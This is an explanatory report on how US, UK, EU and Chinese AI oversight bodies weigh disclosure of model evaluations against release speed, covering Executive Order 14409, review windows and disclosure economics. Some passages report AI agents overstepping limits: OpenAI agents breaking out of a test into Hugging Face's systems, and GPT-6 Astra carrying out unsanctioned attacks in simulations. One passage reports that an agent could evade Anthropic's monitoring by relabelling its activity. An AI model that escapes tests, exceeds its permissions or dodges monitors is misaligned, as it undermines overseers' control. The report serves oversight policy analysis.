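# How government AI oversight bodies balance transparency duties against deployment speed

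## What do AI oversight bodies do, and what must they disclose?

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through public bodies that test, register, investigate or regulate AI systems for safety. The term "oversight body" covers all of these, whether or not they can block a release. Most of these bodies are new. The United Kingdom launched what it describes as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety in November 2023, and the United States founded a counterpart the same year. The European Union, several US states and China have assigned related work to their own offices.

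An AI oversight body must decide how long to examine a system and how much of what it learns to publish. It faces pressure from the company that wants to sell the system and from many politicians who want their country's companies to stay ahead. A longer examination can find more, but it delays the release or, if the body has no power to delay it, continues after the launch. Publishing the findings lets outsiders check the body's work, but it can also expose trade secrets and, occasionally, test results that would help an attacker.

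### Testing a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write prose, program, answer chemistry questions and operate other software. Because the range is so wide, nobody, including the developer, knows at first everything the model can do, which is why models are tested. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a trick for getting past them.

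The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, listed four testing methods in an early statement of its approach. Automated question sets test a model broadly but shallowly. In red-teaming, experts in a field spend time using the model and trying to break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare how much a person with bad intentions can do with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine. In agent evaluations, testers give the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and track what it does over many steps. The choice of method affects how long testing takes, since a question set may run overnight, while a study with human participants requires recruitment and an ethics review.

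A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department does this work. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone jailbroke it.

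A spring 2026 test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) is one example of what oversight bodies disclose. AISI had built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, from the US developer Anthropic, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

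The result is striking but limited. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. But the score was still rising when the model reached the testers' computation limit, and a higher limit would probably have produced a higher score. The score therefore depends on how much effort the testers could put in. It also has no pass mark, so somebody still has to decide what a success rate of 3 in 10 means for a release.

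### Evaluators, regulators and licensing authorities

Whether an oversight body can decide on the release of an AI system depends on its legal powers, and evaluators only test systems. AISI, for example, said in 2024 that it was "not a regulator", was not responsible for release decisions and did not aim to designate any system as safe. CAISI is also an evaluator. The five largest US developers all give it early access to their models by agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but it has no permanent legal standing. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal obligation to listen to it.

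A regulator can demand information and impose fines. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, is one example. Developers do not need the office's permission to launch a model, but it may hold them accountable for the launch afterwards.

A licensing authority can refuse a release. For example, new medicines cannot be lawfully sold in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). China's Cyberspace Administration has nearly the same power over chatbots and similar services, since many providers must register before they open to the public. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a licensing authority for frontier models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, sets up voluntary reviews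 and expressly does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

British politicians have argued about whether testing without a veto is enough. In a House of Lords debate of June 2026, printed in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that the company had released them regardless. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch, but neither confirmed nor denied the rest. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed access to models, safety evidence before release and the power to stop among the gaps in British law. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons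 Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The government has moved part of the way. In October ministers tabled a clause to give themselves broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). Yet at the start of December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* still had the prime minister "offering" AISI's evaluations to developers.

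A government may also hold a power that its oversight body lacks. CAISI, the US evaluator, cannot block a release, but the US government can. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models, and the company switched both off for its customers (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and its secretary said it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, four weeks after an executive order that disclaimed any approval requirement. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first major use of export law against AI models rather than chips. CAISI is part of Commerce but, according to Transformer, played only a peripheral part in the decision.

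### Two transparency duties and four audiences

A transparency duty is a legal or self-imposed duty to disclose information. People often confuse a company's duty to disclose information about its model with a government's duty to disclose information about its own conduct.

A company's disclosures include the tests it ran, the risks it found and the incidents that followed. Companies usually make these disclosures in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, partly to add that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

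Governments have disclosed little about their test results, rules and decisions. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, Transformer reported. In the UK, a minister's written answer to Parliament described publication as an aim rather than a duty, saying that AISI "aims to publish results" where commercial and security sensitivities allow (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister refused to say which models AISI has had access to. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary testing framework, but it withheld the document, the testing metrics and the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished five weeks later. Amos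 Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye", and that this was not happening (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*).

The two duties can also partly substitute for each other. Transformer found several weaknesses credited to AISI in the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, and none credited to CAISI. A reader could therefore learn some of a government's findings from a company's document, although the company edits that document.

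Disclosures also differ in who receives them. The narrowest audience is the regulator, or whichever body receives the company's information first. The next is other government agencies. In the US, experts from across the government take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through an interagency task force, sometimes in classified settings. The third is vetted outsiders, such as the trusted partners under Executive Order 14409, organisations that get a powerful model before its general release. The widest audience is the public. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a similar range of audiences for British findings, which go to AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts as well as into public reports.

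Tiered disclosure means giving these audiences different amounts of the same information. One reason for it is the information hazard, a risk that arises when true information, such as a working jailbreak, becomes known. AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential, because a developer that knew the test could prepare its model for it. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could itself attract malicious actors.

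### Review window and publication lag

Discussing speed accurately requires two measures of time. The review window is the time an oversight body has to examine a system before release. The publication lag is the time between the system's release and when the government publishes its findings on it.

Two hypothetical models, Heron and Plover, both go on sale on 30 April. Heron's developer gives the government access on 1 March, and the government publishes its findings on 2 May, so the review window is 60 days before sale and the publication lag is 2 days after it. Plover's developer gives access on 27 April, and the findings appear on 30 September, so the window is 3 days and the lag is 153 days. Heron had a thorough review, and its early customers could read the results. Plover's customers used the model for five months before they could read the findings of a three-day review.

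Real cases are more complicated because a government may publish its findings in pieces or never. The AI Security Institute's list of publications gives 28 September 2026 as the date for its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations. That is a lag of 25 days from the date of the system card, for one finding on one kind of behaviour. The end of the window also needs careful definition, because Executive Order 14409 provides for government access of up to 30 days before the developer releases a model to other trusted partners, and general release may come later.

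The table covers seven bodies. Two of them, the FDA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates US road safety, are included for comparison.

| Body | Can it block a release? | Must it publish? | Does it face a deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI/CAISSI (US) | No | No duty to publish its evaluations | No binding one; the 2026 order allows up to 30 days' access if the developer agrees |
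| AISI (UK) | No | No; it aims to publish where possible | None in law; the developer's launch date is the practical limit |
| AI Office (EU) | Not beforehand; the Commission can later require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | In part: a list of the models with systemic risk, but not its case files | No fixed review period before release |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | No; it receives incident reports | A yearly summary of incidents without names, from 2027 | For the yearly summary only |
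| Cyberspace Administration (China) | In practice yes, for many services open to the public | Registered services, but not test results | 30 working days for algorithm filings; none in the 2023 rules on generative AI |
| FDA (US) | Yes, for new drugs | Yes, including its reviews of newly approved drugs | Yes: goals of about 10 months for a standard drug review and 6 for a priority one |
| NHTSA (US) | Not beforehand; carmakers certify their own vehicles, and it can order recalls | Yes, including crash-test results and recalls | None before sale, since it approves no models |

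Most bodies that oversee frontier models, including CAISI and AISI, do not approve models. Ministers therefore have no applications to speed up, and companies have no approval date to lobby over. Pressure for speed instead affects the bodies' access to models, the time they have for testing, and what they publish.

Developers decide what access evaluators get. They can hand over a model early or late, with or without safeguards, and the Commons committee heard that independent evaluators have no guarantee of getting one at all. The time allowed for testing can be negotiated before any model arrives. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 had a window of 90 days, but the signed text has 30, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A shorter window allows fewer attempts and smaller budgets, and the Mythos result suggests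 that such a test will tend to understate what a model can do. Publication is easier to give up than access or test time, since a developer can launch without it. CAISI kept testing models after June 2026 but stopped publishing reports.

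## When does disclosure slow a release, and when can it speed one up?

An oversight body that reviews an AI system can approve one that goes on to do harm (a "harmful release") or hold up one that would have made people better off (a "needless delay"). A longer review makes harmful release less likely and needless delay more likely. Disclosure affects both, because preparing a publication takes time and its readers may make the next review quicker or more accurate.

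### Why harmful releases get more attention than delays

Economists have studied this problem longest in drug regulation. When the FDA approves a drug that injures people, reporters and congressional committees can trace the injuries to a decision. They usually can't do the same when a patient dies while a useful drug is still under review. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin* says that approving a harmful product can be "a career killer" for the officials involved, while delaying a good one is "usually a nonevent". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, written by critics of the agency, concludes that the FDA systematically leans towards delay. It names AIDS patients as a rare group organised and vocal enough to make officials answer for withholding a drug.

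Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate what patients lost when fewer new drugs reached the market after a 1962 US law. Congress had passed the law after thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused birth defects in Europe. Until then, the FDA had at most 180 days to reject a new drug as unsafe. The law removed that limit and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The number of new chemical entities, drugs based on a single formula that nobody had sold before, fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman's statistical model, fitted to the years before the law, predicted about 41 a year afterwards if nothing had changed. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

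That figure leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, which Peltzman did not cover in the paper. The law also raised the standard of proof as well as lengthening the review, so the loss can't be attributed to delay alone. But speed can clearly be worth a great deal. *Peltzman Revisited* finds "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) explains why a regulator might delay approval even when nobody has bribed or bullied it. The regulator wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. As noisy test results arrive, it repeatedly decides whether to approve the product or wait for more. Waiting is useful because the next result may change the regulator's estimate of the danger, but it becomes less useful as evidence accumulates. A recall cannot repair the regulator's reputation, because everyone already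 knows it approved the product. The regulator therefore approves only when the apparent benefits outweigh both the danger and the value of waiting for another result.

In Carpenter's model, political pressure speeds up approval when a disease has many sufferers and they are well organised. Companies that submit many products also get faster decisions, because the regulator starts out less uncertain about them. Up to a point, this holds even for a company with a poor safety record.

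This theory fits AI only in part. Most AI oversight bodies do not approve anything, so they have less reputation at stake in a release, and AISI's refusal to designate any system as safe limits what people can blame it for. With AI, the harm from delay may also be easier to see than the harm from a release. Delay falls on a few large companies that know what each week costs them and can reach ministers, while the victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. When export controls took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline in June 2026, customers lost products they were already using. The FDA's caution is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI evaluator will favor delay or release. Carpenter's point about familiarity probably applies better to AI, since CAISI sees model after model from the same five developers and would have more to learn about a newcomer.

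### A model of the review window

A small model shows how the two errors determine the best length for a review. All the numbers in it are invented.

Each day of waiting costs society B. There is a chance p that the system has a serious fault that its developer missed, and a fault that nobody finds before release costs H. Testing finds faults at a rate k. After d days, the chance that a fault exists and is still undetected is p × e^(−kd), which falls fast at first and then more slowly. The total expected cost is:

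Bd + pH × e^(−kd)

The best window ends on the day when one more day of testing would cost as much as it saves. That gives:

d = ln(kpH/B) / k

With B = 1, H = 1,000, p = 0.1 and k = 0.1, the best window is 23 days. By then the chance of a missed fault has fallen from 10% to 1%. The table shows what happens when one value changes. In the last two rows, the true value of H is still 1,000, but the agency acts as if it were higher or lower because of the blame it expects.

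| Case | Window | Chance of a missed fault at release | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 23 days | 1% | 33 |
| Outside checking raises k to 0.15 | 18 days | 0.7% | 25 |
| Agency fears blame for missed faults (acts as if H were tripled) | 34 days | 0.3% | 37 |
| Agency expects blame mainly for delay (acts as if H were 0.3 times as large) | 11 days | 3.3% | 44 |

In this example, disclosure that leads to outside checking makes the release safer and brings it forward by five days. Of the two agencies that respond to blame, the one that hurries does more harm. The early days of testing remove the most risk, so cutting them does more harm than adding days at the end.

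Better testing, meaning a higher k, shortens the best window only when kpH/B is greater than e, about 2.7. If H were 200 instead of 1,000, raising k from 0.1 to 0.15 would lengthen the best window from 6.9 to 7.3 days, because a test that was barely worth waiting for would now justify a little more time. If kpH/B is 1 or less, the best window is zero. The model also assumes that developers can fix a fault as soon as someone finds it. Economists have estimated the gains and losses from faster drug review, as *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* does for review fees and deadlines, but the real values of B, H, p and k for a frontier model are unknown.

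Waiting can also be useful in itself. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that chooses a release window, after which attackers and defenders race to exploit or patch software flaws. Attackers need only a working exploit, while defenders must write a patch, test it and wait for users to install it, so attackers have the advantage if both sides get a new model on the same day. If defenders get it first, they gain a lead, and the developer's best window balances that gain against the cost of delaying the public release. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

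Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of AI capability from a panel of language models, so the direction of their result deserves more confidence than its size. In the invented example, useful work by defenders would lower B, the daily loss from waiting. Halving B would lengthen the best window from 23 to 30 days.

### How publication costs time and access

Publishing findings does not in itself delay a release. A body without a veto can publish after the launch, so the extra work delays publication without changing the review window. The work reduces safety if the testers must do it before a fixed launch date. In the invented example, if AISI-style testers had 23 days and spent 5 of them preparing a report, the chance of missing a fault would rise from 1% to about 1.7%.

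*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps that take time when independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. Before the developer hands over documents, lawyers and other staff may have to review them and redact personal data and unrelated secrets. The developer also reads the evaluator's draft before publication. The paper proposes that the developer be allowed to redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and that the evaluator tell readers if a redaction affects the conclusions.

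Checking a draft report can take longer than planned. In summer 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They planned two days on site but stayed for six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of the report. The four extra days improved the report and, because the investigation followed an incident, did not lengthen a pre-deployment evaluation.

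Editing a report for publication is harder when some of its details could be dangerous to release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends tiered disclosure, with overall results for the public and detailed evidence only for affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Someone with technical knowledge still has to decide which details are dangerous, and in a small evaluation body that person may also be running the tests.

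Caution can leave a public report with little detail. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies' published results were often too vague to inform policy. Companies also rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards, so readers could not tell whether a model with a good score lacked a dangerous skill or only refused to use it. Bowen and colleagues want companies to give approved government bodies both sets of results. This tiered disclosure would give officials the details without making them wait for a version that is safe to publish.

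An evaluator that publishes its findings could also lose its access. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that expects an embarrassing report can decline to take part. Charnock and colleagues list four levels of publicity, from saying nothing to publishing a detailed report, and suggest that less publicity may make developers more willing to join. Developers also have legal worries, because the board minutes and incident reports they share may become subject to compelled disclosure.

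Even a few withdrawals could cancel the benefit of publishing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every review lasts 23 days and that publication raises k from 0.1 to 0.15. The chance of a missed fault falls from 1% to about 0.3% for models that are reviewed, but it is 10% for any model whose developer withdraws. If publication causes more than about 7% of developers to withdraw, more faults get through than before.

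The claim that developers would leave rests more on argument than on evidence. Charnock and colleagues make a general case that does not rest on a documented withdrawal. One case points the other way. In March 2026 a METR evaluator spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which METR described publicly. Anthropic's chief executive later committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously. But a company may find it easier to invite a private evaluator than a government agency whose findings could lead to new rules.

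A developer can also influence an evaluator without leaving. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the economics of certifying other companies' products. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, so the agencies have a reason to be generous. Garages that test car emissions may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. CAISI and AISI do not depend on developers for fees, but they do depend on them for early access, which could have a similar effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found that none promised to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

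### How publication saves time

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes that the original testers missed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the names of tests from the release reports of five developers, three of them Chinese, and audited those that appeared in at least two reports. The auditors could select tests this way only because the developers had disclosed which ones they ran. Correcting a flaw in a widely used test can improve many later reviews that rely on it.

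Published findings can also save other developers from having to search for the same weaknesses themselves. METR reported that Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitoring altogether by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. Any developer with a similar system can now check for that weakness before an evaluator arrives.

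Disclosures save time only if they are detailed, and often they are not. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms and say little about their methods, and some analyses suggest that reporting has got worse. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators report when they ran each test, who received the results at each stage, and what restrictions prevented the publication of other results. Readers could use this information to work out the review window and the publication lag, and to see whether a favourable report had left out unfavourable tests.

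Early disclosure to the evaluator alone can also save time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can test intermediate versions of a model during training. This testing need not delay the release, and it may reveal problems that would be hard to see in the finished model.

Companies may also prepare better if they know the results will become public, though the evidence comes mostly from simpler products. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which restaurants improved hygiene after inspection grades became prominent. But Dranove and Jin describe a harmful side effect of hospital report cards, which led providers to protect their scores by avoiding the sickest patients.

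A duty to publish can reduce testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. An AI developer could likewise avoid testing for a dangerous skill so that it has nothing to report. Publication is therefore more likely to improve preparation when someone other than the developer chooses the tests.

### Would developers with good results publish anyway?

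A well-known economic argument implies that governments need not publish evaluations or require companies to do so. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981. If four developers have models that deserve safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and none of them publishes, customers assume that each model deserves the average, 60. The developer with 90 publishes to stand out. The average of the remaining three is now 50, so the developer with 70 publishes too, and then the one with 50. Only the developer with 30 stays silent, and customers can infer from this that its model is the worst. Economists call this process "unraveling".

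Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result, and most of them do not hold for AI evaluations. One is that quality lies along a single scale, but a model can be good at refusing chemistry questions and bad at staying within its permissions. Another is that sellers know the quality of their own products, but developers do not know everything a new model can do. Customers must also know how quality varies across the market, which is hard when many results are secret, and be willing to pay for any improvement. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it, so a customer may have little reason to pay more for a safer one.

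Another assumption is that disclosure costs nothing, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure can still occur when it has a cost, as long as publishing is worth at least that cost to practically every company. Ordinary redaction costs would probably not stop a developer with good results from publishing them. The prospect of a lawsuit might, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that reporting on risks could expose companies to lawsuits.

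Customers must also interpret a lack of disclosure correctly. Erlei and colleagues tested this in an experiment where people could delegate decisions to AI systems of varying quality. Without information about quality, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. In a market full of bad systems, participants with full information still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experiment tested everyday accuracy, not dangerous capabilities, but it suggests that a short report can help customers and that even a complete one will not remove all their doubts.

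The argument fits what companies publish about capabilities better than what they publish about risks. Developers advertise strong capability results because customers pay for them. The Transparency Index found that only 4 of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Some of the other nine may have had no results to hide, but customers cannot easily tell an untested model from one that did badly. Companies can also stay silent after a public failure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on the behaviour of Bing Chat, the AI search assistant it announced in February 2023, although an account of the company's technical and organisational choices could have helped other researchers.

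## How does the United States review frontier models before release?

The United States government tests a frontier model before release only if the developer agrees. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies whose models passed a capability threshold to share the results of their own safety tests with the government before public release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). The order invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over private industry for national defence. The order gave officials no power to refuse a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

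### The testing agreements

Voluntary testing continued after the 2023 order ended. In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting on the tests. NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* reported that CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

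CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that month, often on model versions with reduced safeguards. That total does not show how long any review lasted or whether any led a developer to change its plans.

Claude Mythos Preview made the arrangement look inadequate. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and limited it to a small group of organisations because of its hacking ability. According to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about it. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the classified information or advanced hacking expertise to judge such a model. Commerce wanted CAISI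 to keep leading evaluations, but the intelligence agencies also wanted to lead them.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 moved the lead away from Commerce. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review process. Commerce has a consulting role through NIST, and the section does not mention CAISI. The process has four steps:

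1. The agencies write a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model under development qualifies. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and the president's assistant for science and technology.
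3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must accept conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

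The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process. CAISI could still test it by agreement.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that hands over a model five days before its partners get it still complies. The order sets no deadline for the NSA director's decision in the second step, so a slow decision could use up time the developer set aside for the review. The order also does not require officials to pass or fail a model at the end, or to publish their findings.

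Section 3 ends by disclaiming any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The agencies finished the detailed framework in August but have not published it.

Many summaries misstate when the 30 days end. O'Brien's report for the Associated Press describes vetting of models "for up to a month before their public release". The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* gives the rule correctly in its list of provisions but opens by describing a review before public release. The official White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, omits the length of the window.

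The government can have access to a model for much longer before its public release than before its release to partners. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 July and to the public on 1 September. Under the order, the government could get access on 1 June, 30 days before the banks and 92 days before the public. If the developer released the model to partners and the public on the same day, the two periods would be equal. The order sets no minimum gap between the two releases.

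### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. Accounts of its review window differ. Kahn reported that companies could submit models up to 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at least 90 days, and Broadband Breakfast cited a New York Times report of 14 to 90 days. Participating developers could have chosen a short review under "up to" 90 days but not under "at least" 90.

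The period's end point may have changed as well as its length. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), based on a leaked draft, describes access for the government and trusted partners before public release. If the draft's 90 days ended at public release, they included time when partners already had the model. The signed order's 30 days end before partners get the model. The government could therefore have lost less time than the 60-day difference suggests, and in the example with the banks it would have lost none. But reporters also described the signed order's period as ending at public release, so their accounts of the draft can't establish when its 90 days ended.

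The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, had telephoned Trump that morning. According to Kahn, Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier in the week and indicated that he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting could work as a licensing regime in practice and slow down new models, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Press reports said Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had made similar calls, but according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining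 to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

Bessent wanted the order because he worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely damage the banking system, and its cancellation surprised him, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, favoured a framework in which companies would voluntarily keep the government informed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the draft was too weak. One official described Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as "caught in the middle", trying to both satisfy industry and protect the government. These descriptions come from unnamed officials who spoke to Politico, as relayed in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*.

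Developers were also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the draft, and one official claimed that all the companies consulted had agreed to abide by it. However, Gulf News relayed reports that technology companies had pushed for a 14-day review rather than a 90-day one. After Trump signed the shorter version, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called it an important step.

Sacks also welcomed the signed order. He wrote that the cut to 30 days was "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their models. He added that officials had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not every new version, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

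Sacks's role in the wording is less certain. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) relayed Axios's claim that he had secured both the shorter window and the clause against mandatory licensing. But Frazier and Rozenshtein quote that clause from the leaked May draft, and Gulf News also reports that it was there, so the shorter window is the clearer concession.

Whether a 30-day review would delay a release depends on what the developer does during those 30 days. Suppose a company needs 25 days for its final checks before it gives a model to partners, and the government can test the same version during that time. A 30-day review would then delay the release by 5 days, and a 90-day review by 65. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day window is "a real cost in a fast-moving race", because a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. Sacks could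 be right that a 30-day window would cause most developers little or no delay, if their own preparations take about a month and the model does not change much during that time.

Longer reviews also mean more models under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who counted six model releases in a recent three-month period. At that rate, reviewers who spent 90 days on every model would have about six under review at any time. If they spent 30 days, they would have about two, or fewer if Sacks is right about which models count. A small staff might learn more from the shorter reviews because it would have fewer models to test at once.

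### Has government review delayed a release?

Officials have restricted access to at least two Anthropic models, but in neither case was the company simply waiting for a voluntary review to finish.

Government officials knew about Mythos Preview in February, two months before its announcement, according to The Daily Beast. Anthropic itself decided to limit the release, giving the model to the government and to selected technology companies and banks under a programme called Project Glasswing. The White House then blocked Anthropic from adding more companies, according to press reports that Kahn cites. By 2 June Anthropic had added another 150 organisations, so the block was either temporary or partial. The block does look like a delay, though it concerned who could use a model already in limited release.

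OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 only to approved partners, and tests by the company and by AISI in Britain found the model almost as capable as Mythos. Yet Kahn reported that the US government examined the growth of OpenAI's programme less closely than it did Glasswing. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in scrutiny came from the models and how much from the government's relations with the two companies.

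The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had a far larger effect on customers. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 earlier the same week, after working with the US government and others on safety. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barring access by foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities.

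Anthropic objected that it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that works on some harmful requests but not most. It argued that this did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, publicly defended putting national security ahead of "revenue cycles". Her post did not describe the jailbreak, so outsiders could not use it to judge who was right.

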